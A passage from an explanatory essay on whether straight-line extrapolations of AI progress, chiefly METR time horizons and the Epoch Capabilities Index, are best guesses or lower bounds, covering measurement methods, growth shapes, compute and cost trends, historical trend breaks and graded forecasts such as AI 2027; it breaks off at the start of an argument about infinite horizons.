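# Is a straight-line extrapolation of AI progress a forecast or only a lower bound? The case for and against super-exponential takeoff

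## The trends and the shapes of growth

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) extend a measured trend. A researcher tests a series of AI models, plots each result against the model's release date, fits a line and extends it into the future. This method requires no theory of how AI works, but it is accurate only if the slope stays the same, and forecasters disagree about whether it will. Some treat the extended line as their best guess. Others treat it as a lower bound and expect progress to be at least that fast, because AI systems now do part of the work of AI research and may speed up their own improvement. Still others expect progress to fall below the line as money, chips or data run short.

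AI models now complete some software tasks that take a skilled person a day or two. A concrete version of the question is when they will complete tasks that take a month.

Most straight-line extrapolations of AI progress extend either the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, or the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research organisation Epoch AI. "Linear" means something different for each series.

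### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model completes with a stated probability (50% unless said otherwise). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. On tasks it can do, the model is usually several times faster than the person, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

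The original suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six of them take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. One task of about an hour is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing stock trades run thirty times faster.

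METR then paid professionals in software, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks. They made over 800 attempts, lasting 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts (multiply the *n* times together and take the *n*th root), which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. One of the paper's main authors later estimated, in a note for METR, that the ordinary average would have made task lengths about 25% longer. Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially the long ones, at which more than half of the attempts often failed. The researchers had to estimate the times for 21 tasks themselves.

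Next, each AI model attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues fit a curve to the results:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half, which is why *h* is the 50% point. Suppose *h* is 60 minutes and *β* is 0.86, with natural logarithms. The formula then gives the model an 80% chance at a 12-minute task, 50% at an hour and 20% at five hours. The fivefold gap between the 80% and 50% horizons is typical, as Kwa and colleagues found gaps of four to six times. The 50% is an average over tasks, and a model's chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR tested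 GPT-5, an OpenAI model, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range with the model's horizon near its middle. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The trend comes from a second fit, of the logarithm of the horizon against release date. Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days).

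The slope of the time-horizon trend is more certain than any single model's horizon. Tasks that take humans the same time vary a lot in how hard they are for AI, so a suite with unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon together and leaves the slope roughly unchanged. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger testers took the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check for this bias.

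In January 2026 METR (2026) released a larger suite of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. The doubling time over the whole period since 2019 came out at 196 days, close to the original figure. For models since 2023 it was 131 days, and for models since 2024 it was 89. Part of the change came from the suite itself, since the old tasks had given 165 days for the period since 2023, and METR thinks the new tasks follow a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A doubling time is therefore partly a fact about AI and partly a fact about the tasks someone chose. (METR also corrected a statistical error in its horizon estimates in March 2026, after it had published these slopes.)

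The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 26 AI systems to fit a flexible curve relating the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes and climbed steadily outside that range, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's estimated time horizons range from under 4 minutes for early versions of GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Models in between crossed the easier range, which may explain some of the steepness of the recent trend.

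### The ceiling of the suite

Long tasks are expensive to write and even more expensive to time. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. As models began to pass most of the suite, the time horizon estimates became very imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated in a progress report, and in May 2026 it added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

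Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new METR results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes tasks far longer than the old ones, some of them more open-ended. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

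That weakness affects how well a horizon applies to ordinary jobs. The tasks in the older suites are mostly software work, can be scored by a program, and need little background knowledge. Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors fix problems in METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. AI performance was consistent with the contractors' times. So a "two-hour task" takes a capable newcomer two hours, but may take the person whose job it is much less. The gaps between fields are larger still. METR later found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that real research work inside AI companies shows much slower growth than the chart does.

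### How Epoch combines benchmarks

The ECI addresses a different problem, which is that no single benchmark now covers many years of progress. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and it can't distinguish between weak models that all score near zero or strong ones that all score near 100%. It is informative only for models that score between these extremes, and models now pass through that range quickly.

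Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, stitched the benchmarks together. The idea resembles chess ratings, where a player and a puzzle can both have a number on one scale. If model A and model B took the same test, and B and C took a harder one, then B links the two tests and lets A be compared with C. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and assumes

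$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

A model scores 50% where its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A statistical procedure finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the scores at once, and gives a range of plausible values for each. It uses only the scores, so it does not assume that capability rises with time or computing power. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that the organisation rescales scores before fitting so that random guessing counts as zero, and allows for known errors in the questions. Epoch AI's *Overview* counted 41 benchmarks in the index by mid-2026.

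Epoch AI sets the ECI scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own an abstract number, but expected scores on a particular benchmark make it concrete. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes, so a model that goes from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

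Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the leading models had risen by a roughly steady amount each year, about as much as the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, and they extended that straight line into what they called a naive forecast. Their index covers far more kinds of test than METR's tasks do, but it shares the flaws of the benchmarks it combines, since developers can tune a model to score highly on well-known benchmarks without making it better at much else.

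### Linear, exponential and faster

People call both exercises "linear extrapolation", which is a bit misleading. For time horizons, the line is straight on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps multiply the horizon by equal factors, so the horizon in hours grows exponentially. For the ECI, the line is straight on the index's own scale.

In Epoch's formula, each extra ECI point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor, $e^{\alpha}$. On ARC-AGI, ten points multiply the odds by about eight. METR's formula has the same form, with log *h* in place of *C*. A steady climb on either chart therefore multiplies the odds on a fixed test by a constant factor each year, as long as the slope *β* stays constant. Acceleration would appear on either chart as an upward bend in the line.

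The shapes of growth have exact definitions:

- Linear growth adds the same amount in every period.
- Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so its doubling time is constant.
- Super-exponential growth has a doubling time that keeps shrinking.
- Hyperbolic growth is super-exponential growth that, taken literally, reaches infinity at a finite date.

Every row in the table below starts at 16 hours and reaches 20 after one period. The numbers are invented for illustration. The linear row adds 4 each period, and the exponential row multiplies by 1.25. In the super-exponential row, the multiplier starts at 1.25 and rises by 0.05 each period. The hyperbolic row is 80 divided by the number of periods left until period 5.

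| Growth | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 | 36 |
| Exponential | 16 | 20 | 25 | 31 | 39 | 49 |
| Super-exponential | 16 | 20 | 26 | 35 | 49 | 71 |
| Hyperbolic | 16 | 20 | 27 | 40 | 80 | no finite value |

After two periods the rows range from 24 to 27, a spread many times smaller than METR's error bars. By period 4 the largest value is two and a half times the smallest.

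The hyperbolic row reaches infinity because its doubling times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. The first doubling takes 2.5 periods, the next 1.25, the next 0.625, and the infinite series adds up to exactly 5. Doubling times also shrink in the super-exponential row, from about 3.1 periods to 1.9 over the table, but too slowly for their sum to stay finite, so that curve never reaches infinity. Since no real quantity reaches infinity, a hyperbola fitted to data is best read as a claim that growth speeds up until something outside the formula stops it.

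METR compared several of these shapes for models released from 2019 to March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a linear or a hyperbolic curve. METR also rejected a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, because growth had shown no sign of slowing. That is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential. METR points out that tiny differences in the early data can enormously change the level at which the fitted curve flattens.

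### From two days to a month

If we assume that growth stays exponential, we can answer the question about month-long tasks with arithmetic. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times 16 hours. Since log₂(10.4) is about 3.4, the horizon has to double 3.4 times to go from 16 hours to a month.

| Doubling time | Models it comes from | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to 2025 | about 23 months |
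| 131 days | since 2023 | about 15 months |
| 89 days | since 2024 | about 10 months |

All three rows extend a straight line on the same kind of chart. The choice of which past period to fit changes the projected date by more than a year, even before accounting for any acceleration. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would reach month-long tasks around mid-2029 based on the long trend, but around 2027 based on the trend from 2024 onward.

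The starting point matters about as much. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. With a 131-day doubling time, a one-month horizon (167 hours) was 21 months away if the true value was at the low end and 6 months away if it was at the high end. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable on Time Horizon 1.1, so that suite could neither confirm nor contradict the straight line between 16 and 167 hours.

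It is unclear what a month-long task would be. The tasks in METR's older suites are self-contained, whereas most month-long human projects involve other people. METR's note on the measure's limits asks whether an AI with a horizon of years would replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager or someone working entirely alone, and concludes that the existing tasks do not determine the answer.

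### Takeoff and the four positions

Much of the interest in these trends is in what they might imply about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is fast if this period is short and slow if it is long. A takeoff forecast differs from a "timeline", which thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* uses to mean the time until some milestone arrives. Someone can expect human-level AI researchers to arrive late and a fast takeoff to follow, or expect them to arrive early and a slow takeoff to follow.

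Forecasters' views about the trend come down to four positions:

1. The line holds, and the doubling time (or the yearly gain in ECI) stays about where it is.
2. The line flattens, because whatever drove recent progress cannot keep growing at the same rate.
3. The line steps up once, to a steeper slope that then holds.
4. The line keeps curving upward, because each model helps to build the next one sooner.

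*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January figures, takes the flattening view and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes up a sizable share of spending on compute. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes the loop behind the upward curve, in which an AI that takes over a large share of coding and experiments makes the next model arrive sooner, and that model takes over more.

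A one-time jump in AI progress and a continuing acceleration are hard to tell apart while they are happening. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes a METR estimate that scores for Anthropic's models on AECI, the company's own version of the ECI, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Either pattern could produce that ratio. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, but argues that the company's unreleased models rule this out.

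The four positions differ on what the straight line can tell us. If the trend stays straight, the line is a forecast. If the trend flattens, the line overestimates AI's abilities and so cannot be a lower bound. If the trend steps up once, a line fitted to older data runs too low, but refitting it to the newer points corrects it. If the trend keeps curving upward, refitting helps only for a while, because each new line will eventually run too low as well.

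## What it takes for a trend to be a lower bound

People who call a straight-line extrapolation of AI progress "conservative" can mean any of three things:

- The line is the best single guess. Progress is about as likely to end up above it as below it.
- The line is a lower bound. Progress is very unlikely to end up below it.
- The line is an underestimate. Progress will probably end up above it.

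Showing that a trend line is a lower bound takes different evidence from showing that it is an underestimate. A forecaster might see a 60% chance that AI speeds up its own development and pushes progress above the line, a 20% chance that the line holds, and a 20% chance that money or chips run short and progress falls below it. The line is an underestimate for this forecaster, but it isn't much of a lower bound, because progress has a one in five chance of falling below it. If the forecaster then learns that AI helps researchers more than anyone thought, the chance of beating the line might rise to 75% while the chance of falling below it stays at 20%. Many arguments for acceleration similarly raise the top of the forecast without raising the bottom.

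Defending the line as a lower bound requires assuming that the inputs behind the trend will keep growing at least as fast as before and that nothing else will push progress below the trend.

### Whether the inputs keep growing

A chart of AI progress over time doesn't show the inputs behind that progress. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, splits them into three factors. The computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year, and investment in hardware grows about 2.5-fold. Algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold, so each year's methods need a third of the computation the previous year's needed to reach the same score. Together, these factors multiply effective compute (training computation times the gain from better algorithms) by about 11 a year, which the report rounds down to ten.

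Investment most obviously can't keep growing at its current rate. At 2.5 times a year, it would increase about a hundredfold in five years, and *METR Time Horizons* puts the cost of scaling beyond 2030 in the trillions of dollars. New data centres also need electricity and memory chips, and suppliers take years to add capacity, so growth could slow even while investors remain willing to pay.

We can estimate the damage if investment stopped growing and the other two factors carried on. Assume that capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so that each tenfold increase buys the same step. The yearly gain would then shrink to

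$$\frac{\ln(1.5 \times 3)}{\ln(1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3)} = \frac{1.50}{2.42} \approx 62\%$$

of what it was. A time horizon that had been doubling every 131 days would double every 211 days instead. To stay on the old line, algorithms would have to improve 7.5 times a year rather than 3. The estimate is also generous, since researchers use hardware to test new algorithms and might find fewer of them without more of it.

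Even forecasters who expect a fast takeoff don't assume that inputs will keep growing at the same pace. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. When the group checked the scenario against events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), it expected growth in both training compute and research staff to slow, which moved its projected takeoff from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The group argues that progress will accelerate because automated research will more than make up for the slowdown. If the slowdown comes first, progress can fall below the straight-line trend for a while even if the group is right about the later acceleration.

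Over the next year or two the premise looks safer. Genewein and colleagues think growth could continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, and point to investment in power and very large data centres. METR staff spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they saw no sign of a major slowdown in algorithms, compute or data over the following 12 months. They said they weren't confident in this conclusion and had changed their minds about possible obstacles several times during the review.

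### Whether anything else breaks the trend

Hartmann (2023) argued in *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* that a single constraint is enough to end exponential growth, and listed five candidates: compute, algorithms, training data, the slowness of real-world experiments and the unpredictability of the world. The blog post *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* argues instead that progress will remain very fast unless several trends, which have held for about a decade, all stop.

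Genewein and Hartmann disagree about how the inputs combine. If the inputs multiply, as in Genewein's formula, progress slows when one stops growing, but growth in the others still drives it. If progress depends on whichever input is scarcest, Hartmann is right that one stalled input is enough to stall it.

The evidence from training data so far favours the multiplying view. Hartmann expected AI to hit its limits "quite soon" and cited an Epoch estimate that high-quality text would run out the following year. The leading model at the time, GPT-4, had a time horizon of about four minutes. Companies responded by training models on tasks that they could generate and check automatically, and horizons kept growing. Thomas Larsen had pointed out in a comment on Hartmann's post that people learn from far less data than language models do, so more efficient methods must exist. Hartmann is right that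 every exponential ends, but he gave no way to tell when, which a forecaster needs to know.

The blog post's analogies have a similar weakness. In early 2020, people who extended the curve of COVID cases did much better than newspapers, which noted that the virus had infected only 300 people outside China. Extending the curve worked for weeks but would have failed badly over a year, because epidemics slow down as people become immune or stay at home. The post also claims that progress would still be explosive if the trends slowed by a factor of five. But a seven-month doubling time would then become 35 months, and the step from a 16-hour horizon to a month-long one would take ten years instead of two, which few people would call explosive.

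Governments or AI companies could also slow AI down on purpose. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) sets this possibility aside by giving dates on the condition that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A lower bound with that condition describes what the technology allows, so actual progress can fall below it without showing that anyone was wrong about the technology.

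### The case for the plain trend

A forecaster who extends the line as a best guess can assume much less than one who calls it a lower bound. The past slope already includes setbacks, so the forecaster only has to assume that they will be about as common in the future. One recent setback was in the size of training runs. The AI Futures Project's best guess in early 2026, with very wide uncertainty, was that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Time horizons kept growing anyway because companies got gains from reinforcement learning instead.

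Averaging also makes a trend more reliable. Genewein and colleagues attribute algorithmic progress mostly to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. If progress is the sum of *n* independent contributions of similar size, its relative variability shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so the total from a hundred small sources varies a tenth as much, relative to its size, as the contribution from one large source. But the sources of AI progress are not fully independent, because chips, staff, data and experiments all depend on the same investors. Averaging therefore protects the trend much better against a failed research idea than against a financial crash that cuts funding for all of them at once.

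The plain trend also includes the help AI gave in the past, so that help would have to grow to bend the line. OpenAI's published figures suggest that it has grown a lot and that the line has bent little so far. A Russian-language news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), says that the company's coding agents went from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. On OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, its leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's own figure for the leading models is 14 points a year since late 2024. So eleven times as much AI labour came with a slope about a sixth steeper, and the two indices may differ enough to explain that gap. However, extra research may take months to show up in a finished model.

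At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher's agents cost about $1,500 a day in September 2026 and $2,400 a day in October. If a nearly straight line requires spending to grow like that, the line will continue only as long as someone keeps paying.

The opposing argument is that AI contributed little to progress in the older data. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers and found that they took longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools. A later METR study, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites, found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thought these were too low because developers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. On this evidence, the trend up to early 2025 is close to what human researchers achieve by themselves. Substantial AI help should therefore lift progress above that trend, provided that the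 other inputs hold up.

### Ord's forecast of a slowdown

The philosopher Toby Ord expects that these trends won't hold for long. Ord (2025), in *How well does RL scale?*, argued that reinforcement learning gives surprisingly little improvement for the compute it uses. Most of the gain comes from teaching models to think for longer about each problem. A company pays for training once, but it pays for longer thinking every time someone uses the model. Companies had also stopped scaling up pre-training, the earlier phase in which a model learns to predict text. Ord concluded that more of the progress would have to come from spending more on each use.

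The timing of the slowdown depends on what share of the training budget reinforcement learning took when companies began to scale it. If it took 1%, multiplying it by ten raises the total by only 9%. If it took half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Progress can therefore be fast and cheap for a few years, then slow once further scaling incurs the full cost of hardware. In a February 2026 comment in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord estimated that companies could increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched pre-training. They could then afford roughly another tenfold increase, since GPT-4.5 had already used ten times more pre-training compute. He expected a bit of slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

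Growth in METR's time horizons had not slowed by November 2026. This is only slight evidence against the guess in *METR Time Horizons* that a slowdown would begin in 2026 or 2027, since 2027 was still to come. It is even weaker evidence against Ord's forecast. He had said he wouldn't be surprised if the horizons kept rising, partly because developers were spending more on each attempt, which a benchmark that ignores cost wouldn't show. A fair test of his forecast would hold the cost per task fixed.

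The main reply is that prices are falling. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch answered Ord with data from a difficult mathematics benchmark, which gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) summarises. Genewein and colleagues cite similar estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 each year since 2023. If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, a task that costs a hundred times too much becomes affordable in two to three years. So high costs would delay the spread of each new ability rather than prevent it. They could still slow progress in the leading models, which are always among the most expensive.

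Reinforcement learning also needs tasks where a program can check success. Newsroom America notes that this method has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where it can take a long time to find out whether a choice was good. Progress could therefore fall below the trend line on tasks that a program can't check, even if it follows the line on those it can.

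Suppose Ord is right and horizons go back to doubling every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that two years of 3.5-month doublings would still leave AI with horizons about ten times longer than without them. The slope since 2024 would then fail as a lower bound, but the slope since 2019 would remain one for years. People who disagree about whether "the trend" is a lower bound often have different trends in mind.

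### A claim of acceleration needs a unit

Any steadily rising quantity can look like a straight line, an upward curve or a flattening one, depending on the scale. The AI Futures Project treats the ECI as linear in the logarithm of effective compute, and has found that the leading AI company's revenue grew tenfold for every 15 ECI points. Naam reports a rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles for every five points. If the ECI rises by 15 points in a year, these relationships imply that the horizon grows eightfold and revenue tenfold. Someone who calls that year's progress linear and someone who calls it exponential may only be measuring it on different scales.

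Labour uplift gives a better example of how a choice of unit can create acceleration. Uplift, *u*, is how many times faster people would have to work without AI to match their output with it. Anthropic's staff surveys put it at 1.25 for coding and then, seven months later, at 4. Measured as *u*, this is growth of 3.2 times, with a doubling time of about four months. The AI Futures Project prefers to track *u* − 1, the extra output that AI adds. That went from 0.25 to 3, which is growth of 12 times and a doubling time of about two months. (Survey answers like these are probably too high, and the AI Futures Project adjusts for that.) The two growth rates are related by

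$$\frac{u'}{u} = \frac{u-1}{u} \cdot \frac{(u-1)'}{u-1}$$

where the prime means the rate of change. If *u* − 1 grows exponentially, the last fraction is constant. The fraction in front of it rises from 0.2 when *u* is 1.25 to 0.75 when *u* is 4, so the growth rate of *u* almost quadruples. One and the same curve is exponential in *u* − 1 and super-exponential in *u*.

A straight line on one scale gives a different forecast from a straight line on another, so a forecaster who calls the line a lower bound on progress has to say which scale it is straight on.

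A sudden change of slope is more robust than a gradual bend, which a smooth rescaling of the measure can produce or remove. If the pace of progress abruptly doubles on some date, it also doubles on that date under any smooth rescaling, because the rescaling multiplies the slopes just before and just after by the same number. *METR Time Horizons* finds that progress on both METR's measure and the ECI became about twice as fast in early 2024, a break that the logarithmic scale alone can't have produced.

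The choice of reliability level, like the choice of unit, can change how the trend looks. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Claude Opus 4.6 looks like a leap on the chart of 50% horizons but lies roughly on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 on the chart of 80% horizons. One commenter suggested that noise had pushed up the recent 50% figures.

The choice of tasks makes an even larger difference. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite, up from an earlier estimate of about four times. It also estimates that horizons on random internal tasks at AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. Naam believes the shortfall is far larger. From data that OpenAI and Google released, he calculates 80% horizons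 of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which are 33 and 41 times shorter than the ECI rule of thumb predicts. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because they use different reliability levels and Naam had to adjust OpenAI's figure for vague or unsolvable requests. Under either estimate, a lower bound on benchmark performance need not be a lower bound on performance in useful work.

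### Processor speeds and genome costs

Two older technologies had trends as smooth as METR's, and the trends broke in opposite directions.

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it runs per second. The first Pentium chips ran at 60 megahertz in 1993, and the first one-gigahertz chips for personal computers came out in 2000, so clock speed was doubling about every 21 months. Extending that line gives about 55 gigahertz for 2010, but desktop processors that year ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz. For decades, engineers had lowered the voltage each time they made transistors smaller, which kept the heat under control. By the mid-2000s they couldn't lower it much further without transistors leaking too much current, so faster chips would have overheated.

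Clock speed stalled because it hit a physical limit, even though the premise about inputs held. Chipmakers kept investing and kept doubling the number of transistors per chip roughly every two years, using the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. A chart of transistors per chip would have shown no break.

By contrast, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell much faster than its earlier trend. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, it fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $7 million in late 2007, halving about every 20 months. Extending that trend gives about $1.3 million for late 2011, but the actual cost was around $8,000. In 2008, sequencing centres had begun switching to machines that read millions of DNA fragments in parallel. The decline later slowed, and a genome still cost several thousand dollars in late 2014.

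Sequencing beat its trend by a factor of more than 100 because of a new method, without any feedback loop, and the gain was mostly a one-time step. So if AI beats its trend, that alone won't show that AI is speeding up its own development. We can't estimate how often trends break from two that were chosen because they broke, but they do show that a good fit to past data gives little warning of a break.

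### The record of AI forecasts

For AI, the long-run trend has so far worked well as a lower bound. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes. The table extrapolates from that figure using the three doubling times METR has published for different periods, and compares the results with two later models.

| Doubling time | February 2026 | September 2026 |
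|---|---|---|
| 207 days (models from 2019 to 2025) | 3.2 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 6.2 hours | 19 hours |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 15 hours | 76 hours |
| Measured | about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | about 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra) |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, is the least certain. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the model can finish tasks on METR's new suite that take humans about a work week. That suite has different tasks from the one used to measure Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute figure.

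Both later models are far above the 207-day line. Even the bottom of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is above it. The lead is now large enough that the line would remain a lower bound for some time even without further progress. If progress had stopped in September 2026, the line would not have reached 40 hours until about March 2028.

The 89-day line did worse, since both measurements fell below it. Going from 60 minutes to 12 hours implies a doubling time of 97 days, and going from 60 minutes to 40 hours implies 105 days. These doubling times are consistent with one steeper exponential over the whole 18 months, but they don't rule out a continuing acceleration, because the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone allows any doubling time from 57 to 144 days.

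Some older forecasts were too slow for a different reason: they extended the wrong trend. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a forecast of when AI would become transformative, based on the computing power it might need. According to a later review by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment on a copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the actual figure was about 200%. Her estimate relied mainly on a study of one image-recognition task. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements on that task, but many remained for the leading models.

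Forecasts that assumed acceleration have tended to predict faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* by estimating a pace for each measurable prediction. A pace of 50% means that progress that took six months in the scenario took twelve in reality. Across categories of prediction, progress by early 2026 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, but the group trusted that figure less because nearly half of those predictions were about compute.

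The parts of the grade varied a great deal:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.
- The 80% time horizon was at 1.04 times the pace of the group's central trajectory for the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve it had originally published, which contained an error.
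- AI's contribution to research speed was furthest behind. One of the authors explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of where it started, and only partly because it grew slowly.

Other forecasters made similar mistakes. In a survey that the AI Futures Project cites, participants expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that overshooting shouldn't lead forecasters as a group to change their views much. The AI Futures Project's timelines got longer during 2025, and the community median dates for general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus also moved later.

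Progress at 65% of the expected pace is evidence against one particular fast scenario. That scenario ran well ahead of the plain trend, so progress could fall short of it without falling below the trend. Progress could also still be accelerating, because a super-exponential curve that unfolds at two-thirds of the expected speed is still super-exponential and reaches the same milestones later.

The grade has since risen. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August, put the pace at 70% to 90%. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this would put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They now expect AI to surpass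 the best human AI researchers in 2027. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, according to *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026).

*AI 2027* still looks too fast on time horizons. The AI Futures Project's central trajectory for the scenario has an 80% horizon of about three work weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. If GPT-6 Astra's work week is a 50% horizon, its 80% horizon is probably 7 to 10 hours, since 80% horizons are usually four to six times shorter. Naam's figures for OpenAI's internal tasks also imply about 9 hours on benchmark tasks. Nine hours is nearly four doublings short of 120, which is more than a year behind at the rate Faisal reports of one doubling every 3.6 months. By the AI Futures Project's reckoning, the world in November 2026 was five months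 ahead of *AI 2027* in how much AI speeds up research, but on public figures it was about a year behind in the length of task that AI can reliably finish.

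## Whether the time-horizon trend must curve upward

The usual case for acceleration depends on AI doing AI research. Two other arguments hold that the time-horizon trend would bend upward even if humans did all the research at a constant pace, because of how the measure works and what long tasks require. If either is right, and the inputs to AI progress keep growing, a straight line on METR's chart will eventually fall below the actual trend.

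### The infinite-horizon argument

In an appendix to METR's original paper, Kwa and colleagues claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have an "infinite" time horizon. The reasoning goes like this:

1. At some finite date, someone will build an AI that can do every task human experts can, with a success rate of at least, say, 80%.
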